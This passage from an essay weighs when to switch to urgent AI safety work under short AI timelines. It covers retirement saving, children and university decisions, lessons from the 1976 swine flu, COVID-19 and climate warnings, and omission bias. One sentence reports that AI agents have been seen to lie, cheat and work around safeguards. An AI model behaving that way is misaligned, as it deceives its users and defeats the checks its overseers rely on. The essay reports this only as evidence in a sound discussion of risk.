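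The essay says these multipliers may be totally wrong. They come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. The case that the subject is neglected has also weakened since the alarm of autumn 2026, which drew in many more politicians and members of the public.

The two sets of numbers move the student's threshold in opposite directions. Suppose the original costs of 1 and 4 left out leverage. Making long timelines 1.3 to 1.5 times as valuable raises the threshold from 20% to between 25 and 27%. Making effort three times as effective on short timelines lowers it from 20% to 8%. Both adjustments could apply at once, because the first measures the value of the future and the second measures how much a person can change. The threshold would then be about 10 or 11%. All of these figures are rough.

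Beliefs about the overall danger can also favor preparing for either short or long timelines. Delaney notes that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may find most of the risk in unusually short timelines, and should work on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain on short timelines may do more good by preparing for longer ones, where people have a better chance of preventing it. He finds the reasons to focus on short timelines slightly stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, that would have been early 2029.

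### Which losses last

Recovery takes time, and people who switch too late have less of it. Losing two years to a failed bill is a setback if AI is 15 years away, but if AI is two years away, there may be no time to recover. This is the sound part of the recoverability argument, and it is a reason to require less evidence for an early switch that is easy to reverse, but not for one that breaks up a team or stops a field from growing.

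The middle row of the table assumes that several years remain. On the right-hand side, they often won't.

| | Switching too early | Switching too late |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Compounding growth that the field cannot make up; a scattered team's unwritten knowledge; serial work that can no longer finish before AI arrives | Control of AI, if people lose it; records of models that nobody inspected at the time; agreements that were possible only before one side took the lead |
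| Slow to repair | Missing classes of doctoral graduates; trust lost through failed warnings; immature methods written into law | Missed bills, if another policy window opens; weak rules adopted in a hurry; shortages of qualified auditors |
| Quick to repair | Closed fellowships, if mentors remain; paused software projects that better AI tools make faster; individual careers with transferable skills | Safety tests that staff can still run before a release; voluntary company commitments; research that AI can soon do |

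## Personal decisions based on short timelines

Someone who changes jobs because AI may soon transform the world also has to decide whether to keep saving for old age, finish a degree or have children. They switch too early if they spend their pension at 35 and live to 90, and too late if they put off everything they care about until a retirement that never comes. Unlike in safety work, nearly all the harm from either mistake falls on that person or their family.

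### What people say they have done

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, has paid nothing for about ten years into the 401(k), an American retirement account, that he opened while working at Google (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told The Atlantic that he expects AI to have automated everything by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people are still around (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*).

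In 2025, Rob Price of Business Insider collected more drastic cases, which 不懂经 (2026) published in Chinese translation in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. "Henry" (a pseudonym), a safety researcher, thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He had sworn off romantic relationships to concentrate on his work and gave a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He was also planning a home shelter against engineered diseases and expected it to cost less than $10,000, including three years of food.

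A former MIT student told Forbes that she left university partly because she feared AGI would kill her before she graduated (Landymore, *AGI In the Sky*).

These are anecdotes, and reporters look for striking ones, so people who worry about AI but keep paying into a pension rarely make the news. When Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong in November, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, the first two replies both favored saving.

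Some parents are saving less for college because of AI, but they are worried about jobs rather than extinction. *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026) reports a survey by the finance company Intuit Credit Karma in which 15% of parents had cut their college savings because they doubted that a degree would be worth its cost in an economy full of AI. *Fidelity* (The College Investor, 2026) reports another survey, which found a record 84% of parents saving for college, up from 74% in 2024. Both results can be true, since parents who cut their savings may still be putting some money aside.

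### Is a pension worth having if it may never matter?

Suppose a worker can save $10,000 a year for five years, then leave the money alone for 30 years. With growth of 5% a year after inflation, the account will hold about $239,000 in today's money. The alternative is to spend the $50,000 now. To compare them, the worker multiplies $239,000 by the chance that the savings will matter:

| Chance that the savings never matter | Expected value of saving |
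|---|---|
| 10% | $215,000 |
| 50% | $119,000 |
| 75% | $60,000 |
| 79% | $50,000 |
| 90% | $24,000 |

Saving is better than spending until the chance that the savings never matter reaches 79%. The threshold formula gives the same figure. Spending loses $189,000 if the savings would have mattered, saving loses $50,000 if they would not, and 189 / (189 + 50) is 79%. Modest doubt about short timelines is therefore enough to justify saving. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether to invest in a pension at those odds. On these numbers, saving is still worth more than four times as much as spending if the chance of extinction is 10%.

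The result depends on how the worker values money at different ages and on how fast it grows:

| Assumption | Chance of never mattering at which spending wins |
|---|---|
| As above | 79% |
| The employer adds 50% to each payment | 86% |
| Growth is 2% instead of 5% | 47% |
| A dollar now is worth two in retirement | 58% |
| A dollar now is worth four in retirement | 16% |

The bottom row describes someone who cares much less about their older self. One reader of *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a 2025 post by David Denkenberger, defended roughly that attitude, arguing that if a person is only a chain of connected mental states, saving for a distant old age is like saving for somebody else. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to save little even if AI never improves again.

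The tables also treat every dollar as equally useful. The first dollars saved matter more than the last, because they keep a person out of poverty at 75 instead of buying a better vacation. Someone unsure about timelines therefore usually does better to reduce their saving than to stop. Denkenberger suggests multiplying normal saving by the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement. If that chance is 50%, someone who would normally save 20% of their pay would save 10%.

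A more careful calculation gives a similar result. It assumes that each 1% rise in spending adds the same satisfaction at any income, and that the worker will have no other money in retirement. Under these assumptions, a 50% chance that savings never matter halves the ratio of saving to spending from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, so the worker would save 11% of pay instead of 20%. Denkenberger's first calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than his rule does.

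### The belief that would justify stopping

Short timelines alone do not make savings useless. A reader of Mowshowitz's *AI Practical Advice for the Worried* complained that such discussions keep confusing the arrival of powerful AI with certain doom.

Suppose a worker is 60% sure that transformative AI will arrive before they retire. If it does, they expect a 40% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of such abundance that nobody needs savings, and a 30% chance of a world where money still matters. The chance that their savings never matter is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If they became certain that transformative AI would arrive before then, that chance would rise to 70%, still below the 79% that would justify stopping saving.

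To pass 79%, the worker would have to be at least 79% confident that transformative AI will come before retirement, and at least 79% confident that it will then bring either extinction or abundance for everyone. Elon Musk expects abundance and thinks saving for retirement won't be an issue in a couple of decades, according to Barchart's *AI may create abundance but can it really replace retirement savings*. But AI could make the world much richer without the gains reaching everyone. Business Insider asked seven experts on personal finance and AI about Musk's idea, and all seven advised people to keep paying into their retirement accounts, according to Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?*.

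If money still matters, savings may be more important than usual. Denkenberger makes an exception to his rule for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, because they will need something to live on. Investments might also grow very fast. Some of his readers would buy shares in AI companies, though one expected thousandfold returns, which is not a sound basis for planning.

Soares may well pass the test. He has said only that the chance of losing the next decade is above 50%, but a pension has to last much longer than that, and he thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who has merely read *AI 2027* and found it plausible probably does not pass.

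### How easily each decision can be undone

A person who skips one $10,000 payment can make up for it by paying in an extra $10,500 a year later, or $16,300 ten years later, if the account's rules allow it. Replacing ten skipped payments would take about $126,000. The shortfall grows slowly enough for someone to notice it and change course.

| Decision | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Skipping a year of retirement saving | Slightly larger payments later |
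| Taking a leave of absence from university | Returning before the leave runs out |
| Leaving university for good | A new application and a later start |
| Taking out a large loan | Years of repayments |
| Letting the last fertile years pass | Often impossible, though frozen eggs may help |
| Having a child | Impossible |

Retirement savings can also be easier to withdraw than people think. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter points out that a Roth account is at least as good as an ordinary taxable one, even for someone who expects the world to end by 2030. Savers can withdraw their contributions to a Roth IRA, an American retirement account funded from taxed income, at any time without a penalty, but they have to leave the investment gains in longer.

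Debt is worse than a gap in saving. A person who borrows $50,000 at 8% above inflation and repays nothing for ten years will owe about $108,000. But most lenders want payments from the first month, so even a borrower who is right about a catastrophe in five years will spend those years repaying the loan. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, they may have to keep repaying it after losing their job to AI.

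Whether students who fear dying before graduation should leave also depends on what they would do instead. A commenter in *How do I plan my life* would discourage almost anyone who wants an influential career from dropping out without an excellent alternative. The commenter suspects that degrees may become more useful as signals of ability. If AI helps every applicant do well on a work test, employers will have more trouble telling them apart. A student waiting for better evidence can take a leave of absence, which gives up much less than withdrawing. The case for leaving is stronger for a student with an expiring job offer than for one who is simply frightened.

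Parents can similarly keep choices open by saving for college. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told a mother of children aged four and five that she should "probably not" bother. Prior reports that Shaan Patel, the founder of a test-preparation company, replied that savings leave a child with choices. Those children will not need the money for more than a decade, and few forecasts about AI are reliable enough today to justify taking that choice away from them.

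### Children

In September, CNN described how Molly Kinder read AI insiders' warnings of extinction on her way home from dropping her children off at school, and stopped in the street (Shammas, 2026, *Parents confront a new fear*).

People who don't yet have children have reached opposite conclusions from the same fear. One reader of Mowshowitz's advice had decided not to have any, to avoid seeing them die young. Another, who was 34, had discussed it with an older partner and thought biological children had become less likely, partly because the couple would not be ready for three years. A third was considering having children sooner, without first saving for child care and education.

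A 25-year-old loses little by waiting for better evidence before deciding whether to have children, but a couple aged 40 may lose the chance altogether. Two people who share every belief about AI can also reasonably make opposite choices, because they may disagree about which mistake would be worse. If someone thinks that wrongly giving up children would be nine times as bad as wrongly having them, the threshold for giving them up is a 90% chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is a child who suffers in the catastrophe may reverse the ratio, which lowers the threshold to 10%.

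### Why a belief can justify a new job but not an empty pension

Someone who puts the chance of short timelines at 30% and has the doctoral student's costs of 1 and 4 should change work, because the threshold for doing so is 20%. They should also keep saving, because 30% is far below the 79% threshold for stopping.

The two decisions differ because safety work might help prevent the catastrophe for everyone, while someone who spends a pension gains only what the money buys. The 30% is the probability of short timelines, and the probability that savings never matter may be much lower. People who change jobs can also usually change their minds, because their skills remain useful if AI turns out to be far away.

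A campaigner can consistently tell legislators that everyone may be dead in ten years and pay into a pension for 2060, though doing both can look insincere. Saving for the future is compatible with a 30% chance of having none, just as buying fire insurance is compatible with expecting the house to stand. One reply to Annapurna argued that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they have a whole life ahead.

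According to a popular story, the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to need them. A reader of Mowshowitz's post looked for a source and found none.

### The case for living differently now

Someone who thinks short timelines are 90% likely would be inconsistent to keep saving as if nothing had changed. Even at much lower odds, postponing what matters most is a loss. A parent who works every weekend until AI is safe cannot get their children's early years back, and a visit to an aging father may not be possible in 2035, whatever happens with AI.

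One reader of Mowshowitz's advice had begun eating out more and living in a slightly nicer apartment, and was willing to work longer in 2050 to pay for it. The reader thought this a good trade even if the future were certain. Another commenter added that very successful savers often die with assets they never used. Spending modest sums more freely now is sensible, but giving up all saving is risky because the person may later be too ill to work or have been replaced by AI.

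Short timelines strengthen the case for some pleasures more than others. Denkenberger notes that if AI goes well, most bucket-list items will probably become cheaper and easier. Rushing to visit Antarctica before superintelligence arrives helps only if AI would have taken away the chance to go later. Time with particular people is harder to postpone, and it often costs little. One person in the forum discussion about how timelines affect people had started throwing more parties and spending more freely while still saving for retirement.

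### The strain of long urgency

That person had also sought counseling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years in a few months. They compared the experience to getting a terminal diagnosis and feeling rather alone with it, and said antidepressants had helped. This is only one account. The forecasts that caused such distress have since moved both earlier and later.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine argues that alarm helps people escape a burning house but is much less useful in a house that sinks into quicksand over decades, where people end up exhausted as well as in danger. Valentine thinks burnout is especially likely when people feel they must act but see no effect from what they do. A commenter replied that 2028 was the wrong date for a review, because most people they knew with fairly short timelines expected the critical period to fall between 2032 and 2037. If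 so, those people need to work at a pace they can keep up for a decade.

Suppose a researcher works 60 hours a week instead of 40 and gets 50% more done. After two years they have done three years' work. If they then burn out and lose a year, they are level with a colleague who worked normal hours, and any lasting damage to their health puts them behind. In that case, the extra hours help only if the work was needed within those two years. This calculation also generously assumes that the sixtieth hour is as productive as the first.

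Stress can also impair the judgment needed for personal decisions. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post warned that intense stress, including stress about world events, can bring on psychosis, and that someone in that state may feel that everyone else is failing to take the situation seriously. The commenter thought most people recover well if they do nothing drastic and irreversible before then, and advised anyone in doubt to talk to someone who can recognize the signs. The weeks after a frightening forecast are therefore a bad time to leave university for good, end a relationship or empty a retirement account. Waiting a month does little harm in most of these cases, and someone can skip a pension payment or take a leave of absence while they wait.

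## What climate and pandemic warnings show about timing

No one will be able to tell for years whether the people now changing jobs and campaigns because of AI moved too early or too late. Governments have faced similar choices over influenza, COVID-19, climate change and a worldwide software fault, and enough time has passed to roughly estimate the consequences of some of their mistakes.

### The swine flu program of 1976

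In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died, according to WNYC Studios. Tests showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns.

The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review written for the next health secretary, reports that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The advisers did not discuss these numbers at the meeting.

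One adviser, Reuel Stallones, later explained the decision with a grid of four outcomes, like the one for the doctoral student. In his grid, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no vaccination program. A program without a pandemic counted as no loss. That sets C_early to zero, which makes the threshold zero, so any chance of a pandemic would justify vaccinating the whole country.

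Three days after the meeting, David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), finished a memo to his superiors. The decision to start production was urgent because manufacturers needed fertilized eggs to grow the vaccine and were about to slaughter the roosters. Sencer combined it with the decision to vaccinate all 213 million Americans, which could have waited. He argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

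When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely a pandemic was, an official answered "unknown". Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the odds had seemed too low to act on. President Gerald Ford announced the program on 24 March.

By late July, nobody in the world had reported a case for six months. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, and 100 million doses sat in vats. Congress took on the liability in August, after a frightening outbreak of lung disease in Pennsylvania that turned out not to be flu.

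Vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million people had the shot in the next eleven weeks, while only one new case of swine flu appeared that nobody could trace directly to pigs. Doctors began to report Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in recently vaccinated people. Officials suspended the program on 16 December, and the new administration soon replaced Sencer.

*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* reports 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently received a swine flu shot. Some of those 532 would have developed it without the shot. The estimated extra risk was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, or about 20 deaths.

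The program could still have been a reasonable bet. That September, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. The program's budget was $137 million. If vaccination would have prevented the whole loss, it was worth the money at any probability of an epidemic above 2.3% (137/6,000). If it would have prevented only a fifth of the loss, the threshold was about 11%, in the middle of the advisers' range.

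Schoenbaum and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of an epidemic and found that a program for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. Only about three in ten adults accepted it.

Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the program 30 years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that protection against flu would have far outweighed the risk of paralysis if the virus had spread. But they accept that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate.

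### Making the vaccine without using it

Russell Alexander, another adviser, had asked in March what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, but nobody answered. In *Reflections*, the lessons chapter of their review, Neustadt and Fineberg treat this as the great missed opportunity. They would have ordered the vaccine at once and made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

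About $100 million of Sencer's original $134 million estimate was for the vaccine, so stockpiling would have saved at most a quarter of the money. But it would have prevented nearly all the other harm, because stored vaccine cannot cause paralysis and CDC would not have risked its reputation on a pandemic that its own experts thought unlikely. Neustadt and Fineberg feared that people would now accuse the agency of raising a false alarm whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine.

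CDC staff had rejected stockpiling the vaccine because it took two weeks to work and air travel could spread flu across the country before clinics were ready. Skeptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody had tested that claim, and two months is a long time in a flu pandemic.

Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that the World Health Organization (WHO) chose to wait and see in 1976 largely because most countries could not make enough vaccine. The choice looks wise in hindsight, but he thinks that if the virus had spread, the pandemic would have peaked before any country could protect its population, as happened in 1957 and 1968. This objection to waiting is weaker for a country that already has the doses and is waiting only to use them.

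The doctoral student could prepare in the same way, by learning to test AI models and arranging a job while continuing the thesis. Suppose this costs 0.2 whatever happens. If timelines are short, a clear trigger will tell the student to switch, but some of the benefit of fast work will be gone by then. If timelines are long, the trigger never comes. With the usual costs of 1 and 4, preparation is the best choice in these ranges:

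| Loss from waiting for the trigger, if timelines are short | Probability of short timelines at which preparing is best |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% to 53% |
| 1 | 7% to 40% |
| 2 | 10% to 27% |
| 3 | None |

The range narrows as waiting does more damage. Once waiting removes 3 of the possible 4, the student may as well decide now whether to switch or stay.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

In 2009 a new H1N1 flu did spread around the world, and this time the dispute was about how dangerous it was. Estimates of deaths range from 105,700 to 395,600, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. That is close to the toll of a fairly mild flu season, although the virus took more years of life because it killed more children and young adults.

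WHO's critics thought it had raised the alarm too readily. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) revealed that scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the guidance, and that WHO had not disclosed this. Gerd Gigerenzer, an expert on communicating risk, told Cohen and Carter that WHO's estimate of 2 billion likely cases had no scientific basis. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* describes a Council of Europe committee's complaint that public money had been wasted.

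Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the review of the 1976 program, chaired an outside committee that reviewed WHO's response. The committee rejected the charge that WHO had overstated the threat, according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011). Its preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance, according to IP-Watch's *Committee nears final review of WHO performance on H1N1 pandemic* (2011). The committee also recommended improvements.

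Part of the quarrel was about the definition of a pandemic. Two Canadian doctors, quoted by Inside Story, complained that WHO had dropped severe disease from the definition shortly before the virus appeared. WHO could then correctly announce a pandemic, but much of the public took this as a prediction of mass death. Leung and Nicoll (2010), in *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, advise officials to distinguish what could happen, and needs preparing for, from what is most likely. People who forecast transformative AI have the same problem when listeners take the forecast as a prediction of extinction.

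The committee's verdict does not show how much trust WHO lost. Even a fall in vaccination the following winter would be hard to interpret, because people might skip a flu shot out of distrust or because the last pandemic had been mild.

The vaccine itself did much less harm than in 1976. TIME's *Study Finds Small Risk Of Guillain-Barre Syndrome From H1N1 Vaccine* reports 1.6 extra cases per million people vaccinated, about a sixth of the earlier rate. The harm from acting too early therefore depends heavily on the action, and planners who estimate it from the most famous failure may set it too high.

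### Late action against COVID-19

In March 2020, Covid-19 was already spreading while governments waited. The UK introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025, the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the response "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, which would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total.

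In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026), the director of the UK's statistics regulator, criticized the Inquiry for presenting a model's estimate of 23,000 as an established fact in its summary. He had also confirmed with the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose evidence the Inquiry had used, that the model had both the voluntary measures and the lockdown starting a week earlier. The 23,000 therefore reflects earlier voluntary measures as well as an earlier lockdown.

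In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, agreed that the wording had been too definite but stood by the conclusion, which rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

In another model, from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, starting England's social distancing and lockdown one week earlier cuts the number of confirmed cases by 1 June from 158,339 to 40,947. Starting two weeks earlier cuts it to 10,494. Each week of delay multiplies the total by about four, as if cases were doubling every three and a half days. In this model, a government that waits two weeks for better evidence faces an epidemic about 15 times as large.

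American modeling gave a similar result. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* reviews a simulation in which taking the same measures a week earlier prevented about 54% of reported deaths by 3 May 2020. The reviewers warned that the model could not show which measures mattered, because it combined them all, and that its results applied mainly to dense cities.

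Comparisons between real places are less clear. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the exact date of an order shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day. The places that acted late did much worse, which suggests there may be a date after which an order loses much of its effect. The timing of a peak is also a poor guide to how many people die.

A broader objection is that the measures cost too much. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) estimates that they may have saved around 300,000 lives in the UK. At about ten years of life each and the £30,000 per year of life that Britain's health service usually accepts for a new drug, saving those lives would justify spending about £90 billion. The paper argues that any reasonable estimate of the cost is much higher, and that the economic damage may eventually shorten lives too.

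This is a serious argument against long lockdowns, but it does not show that waiting was cheaper. The Inquiry thought earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. If so, delay led to more deaths and left governments with only the most expensive remedy. Some of the economic loss would have happened without legal restrictions, because frightened people stay at home.

Waiting for a trigger works badly against a threat that grows this fast. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that it can sometimes be best to hold a measure in reserve while learning more, but that early COVID-19 left effectively no time to learn. In 1976 the government could watch for months with little risk of harm because the virus was not spreading.

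### Arrhenius and the "12 years"

People had far more time to respond to climate change. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Cotra (2026) reckons in *Science and speculation* that something like a scientific consensus took about 80 more years. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, came 94 years after Arrhenius's estimate.

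Only part of that delay was lost time for policy. People burned so little coal in 1896 that Arrhenius expected serious warming to take many centuries, and he thought a milder climate would be pleasant. A government that had abandoned coal because of his paper would have given up most of its industry to prevent a distant and uncertain harm. The harmful part of the delay came later, when emissions were rising quickly and the evidence was already strong.

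Short deadlines for cutting emissions appeared more than a century after Arrhenius's work. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Campaigners and headline writers turned this into a claim that there were "12 years" to save the planet.

The IPCC had described a milestone on the way to a target, not a date on which the world would end. Warming increases with total emissions, so cuts in 2031 will help even if the world misses the target. Someone who took the slogan literally may decide in 2030 that the scientists were wrong or that it is too late to try.

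A deadline can also help, because officials can plan backwards from it and voters can use it to judge them. One missed date does not always ruin a cause. Public concern about climate change and nuclear war has lasted for decades, although many of the most extreme predictions did not come true. However, climate campaigners have been able to keep pointing to rising temperatures, and anyone who names a year for superintelligence may have no similar evidence if that year passes without it.

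### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem had a real deadline that everyone knew. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could mistake 2000 for 1900. Because little went wrong at New Year, people then argued over whether the spending was wasted.

Skeptics note that some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and used products that manufacturers had already fixed. Both may be partly right, since repairing a bank's payment system could have been essential while checking every office printer was a waste.

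Unlike pandemic planners, programmers preparing for Y2K could test what would happen without precautions, by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and seeing what broke. A company that kept the results could later show what its repairs had prevented. AI developers can do something similar by recording how a model behaved in tests before they fixed it, so that people don't take an uneventful release as proof that the testing was unnecessary.

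### A transition that happens once

Flu pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 have given planners several chances to learn. AI forecasters have less evidence than the flu experts of 1976 had. Some of those experts believed that a new pandemic strain appeared about every eleven years, and Neustadt and Fineberg complain that they were overconfident in theories based on only two or three pandemics.

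Repeated outbreaks do not guarantee that governments learn to act sooner. According to *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, expert reviews of the responses to SARS in 2003 and to COVID-19 both found that officials had made the mistake of waiting for "sufficient" evidence. Climate change gives governments a different kind of feedback because the harm builds up and scientists can measure it every year. A government that responds too late suffers more damage but can still limit what comes next. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, they may not get another chance to respond.

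Researchers do get some feedback on AI before that point. Cotra notes that they have already seen AI agents lie, cheat and work around safeguards. But the evidence goes out of date unusually fast. In a METR experiment, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, the design broke down because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

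Cotra doubts that the evidence on AI risk will ever be as solid as the evidence on greenhouse gases. She still thinks scientists have a chance of reaching enough agreement in time to justify serious technical standards, partly because AI's rapid progress keeps giving them new things to study. She also defends the slow pace of science in general, because looser rules of evidence could lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI laws.

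Preparing early and waiting for a warning before acting still makes sense for a threat that comes only once, because the approach just needs some warning to arrive in time to respond. Campaigners can draft an emergency bill without demanding a vote, and AI companies can agree in advance on which test results would make them pause. But preparations need updating. A flu vaccine has to match the current strain, and a safety test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

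Sencer and Millar's rule that overreacting is better than underreacting applies less well to AI safety work. It assumes that a false alarm does little harm beyond wasting money, which may be true of a stockpile but not of a research team that breaks up. COVID-19 doesn't justify switching early in every case either. Acting a week sooner helped because governments had measures that worked immediately, whereas a new safety researcher may need a year to become useful.

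Well-known cases are also a biased sample. People remember 1976 because the program became a fiasco and 2020 because millions died, and knowing the outcome makes either mistake look more obvious than it was. Few remember that doctors found swine flu in two Americans in 1974 and 1975. Both had been close to pigs, the virus did not spread beyond their families, and nobody launched a national program. Waiting was right both times. To estimate how often waiting is right, researchers would have to count every new strain that laboratories reported, including those that never caused an epidemic.

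## How bias distorts the judging of a switch

Psychologists have found several biases that can distort how an organization later judges its decision to switch, or not to switch, to fast work. Omission bias makes harm from acting seem worse than equal harm from doing nothing. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, and hindsight bias makes whatever happened seem to have been likely all along.

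### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 2012), a 1990 study since reprinted as a book chapter, is a well-known demonstration of omission bias. Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. People had to state the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

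A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any risk below 10 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov report in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994) that most people set their limit well below 9. Their average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

An average of 5 means a death from the vaccine counted about twice as much as a death from flu. If the doctoral student likewise doubled the harm from acting, the costs would change from 1 and 4 to 2 and 4. The threshold would rise from 20% to 33%, and a student starting at 10% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 instead of 2.25. Nobody has measured this weight in AI safety organizations, so the doubling is only an illustration.

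The bias also affects moral judgments. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told students about John, a club tennis player due to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it when Lendl orders it, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 students thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, and none thought silence was worse. The students saw the endings side by side, so they could tell that John's intention was the same in both. A later pre-registered experiment with 313 participants reproduced the effect, although most people in the original version saw no difference.

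### Who gets the blame

A foundation that stops funding doctorates can identify the students it has hurt, and a director signed the letters ending their funding. If it funds doctorates for too long, the loss may be a safety law that nobody drafted, with no letter recording the decision not to draft it.

Suppose the director expects three times as much blame for a premature switch as for a late one. The switching threshold that best protects the director's reputation is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, even if the threshold based on harm to the world is 20%. The director may be reasoning well about a bad incentive, which a board could improve by asking for reasons to stay as often as it asks for reasons to switch.

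Missing information can make people hesitate even more. Ritov and Baron found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine was dangerous only to a particular group of children and no test could identify them, even though the overall risk was the same. Evidence about AI has similar gaps. A board may want to wait for the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, even if the board has no prospect of seeing it.

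### Whether omission bias is an error

Spranca and colleagues accept that people often have good reasons to judge causing harm more harshly than failing to prevent it. Someone who causes harm by acting usually meant to, while someone who fails to prevent it may not have noticed. The researchers object only when people still judge the action more harshly even though intentions, knowledge and effort are the same.

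They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that an omission differs from an act mainly in the number of ways to do it. John has few ways to recommend the dressing and many ways to avoid giving a warning, but this difference in number has no moral importance.

Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm, think some harmful acts really are worse than equally harmful omissions. For example, many people would refuse to shoot one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten. Spranca and colleagues reply that giving in to the dictator would set a dangerous precedent, which is reason enough to refuse, and that philosophers' intuitions may be biased too.

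The vaccine evidence is also disputed. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question both whether parents' reluctance shows an omission and whether it shows a bias. Parents may disagree with researchers about the risks. In a mail survey of magazine subscribers, 43 of 103 said they did not or would not vaccinate their children against whooping cough. These 43 were more likely than the others to think the vaccine more dangerous than going without it. Many of them were choosing what they believed was the safer option. But Baron and Ritov cite evidence that omission bias was associated with mothers' resistance to a vaccine, so beliefs about risk may not be the whole explanation.

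For a student deciding about their own career, the distinction between acting and not acting matters little, because a lost opportunity hurts them equally either way. A foundation that promised its students five years of funding owes them something it doesn't owe strangers. It should include the broken promise in C_early, but then it has no reason to raise the threshold again just because switching is an action.

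### When staying becomes the conspicuous choice

Preferring inaction is different from preferring things as they are. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron used scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted, and people still preferred inaction. An organization could switch too early through this kind of inaction. If nearly all its new applicants propose fast projects, it will end up doing fast work unless somebody steps in.

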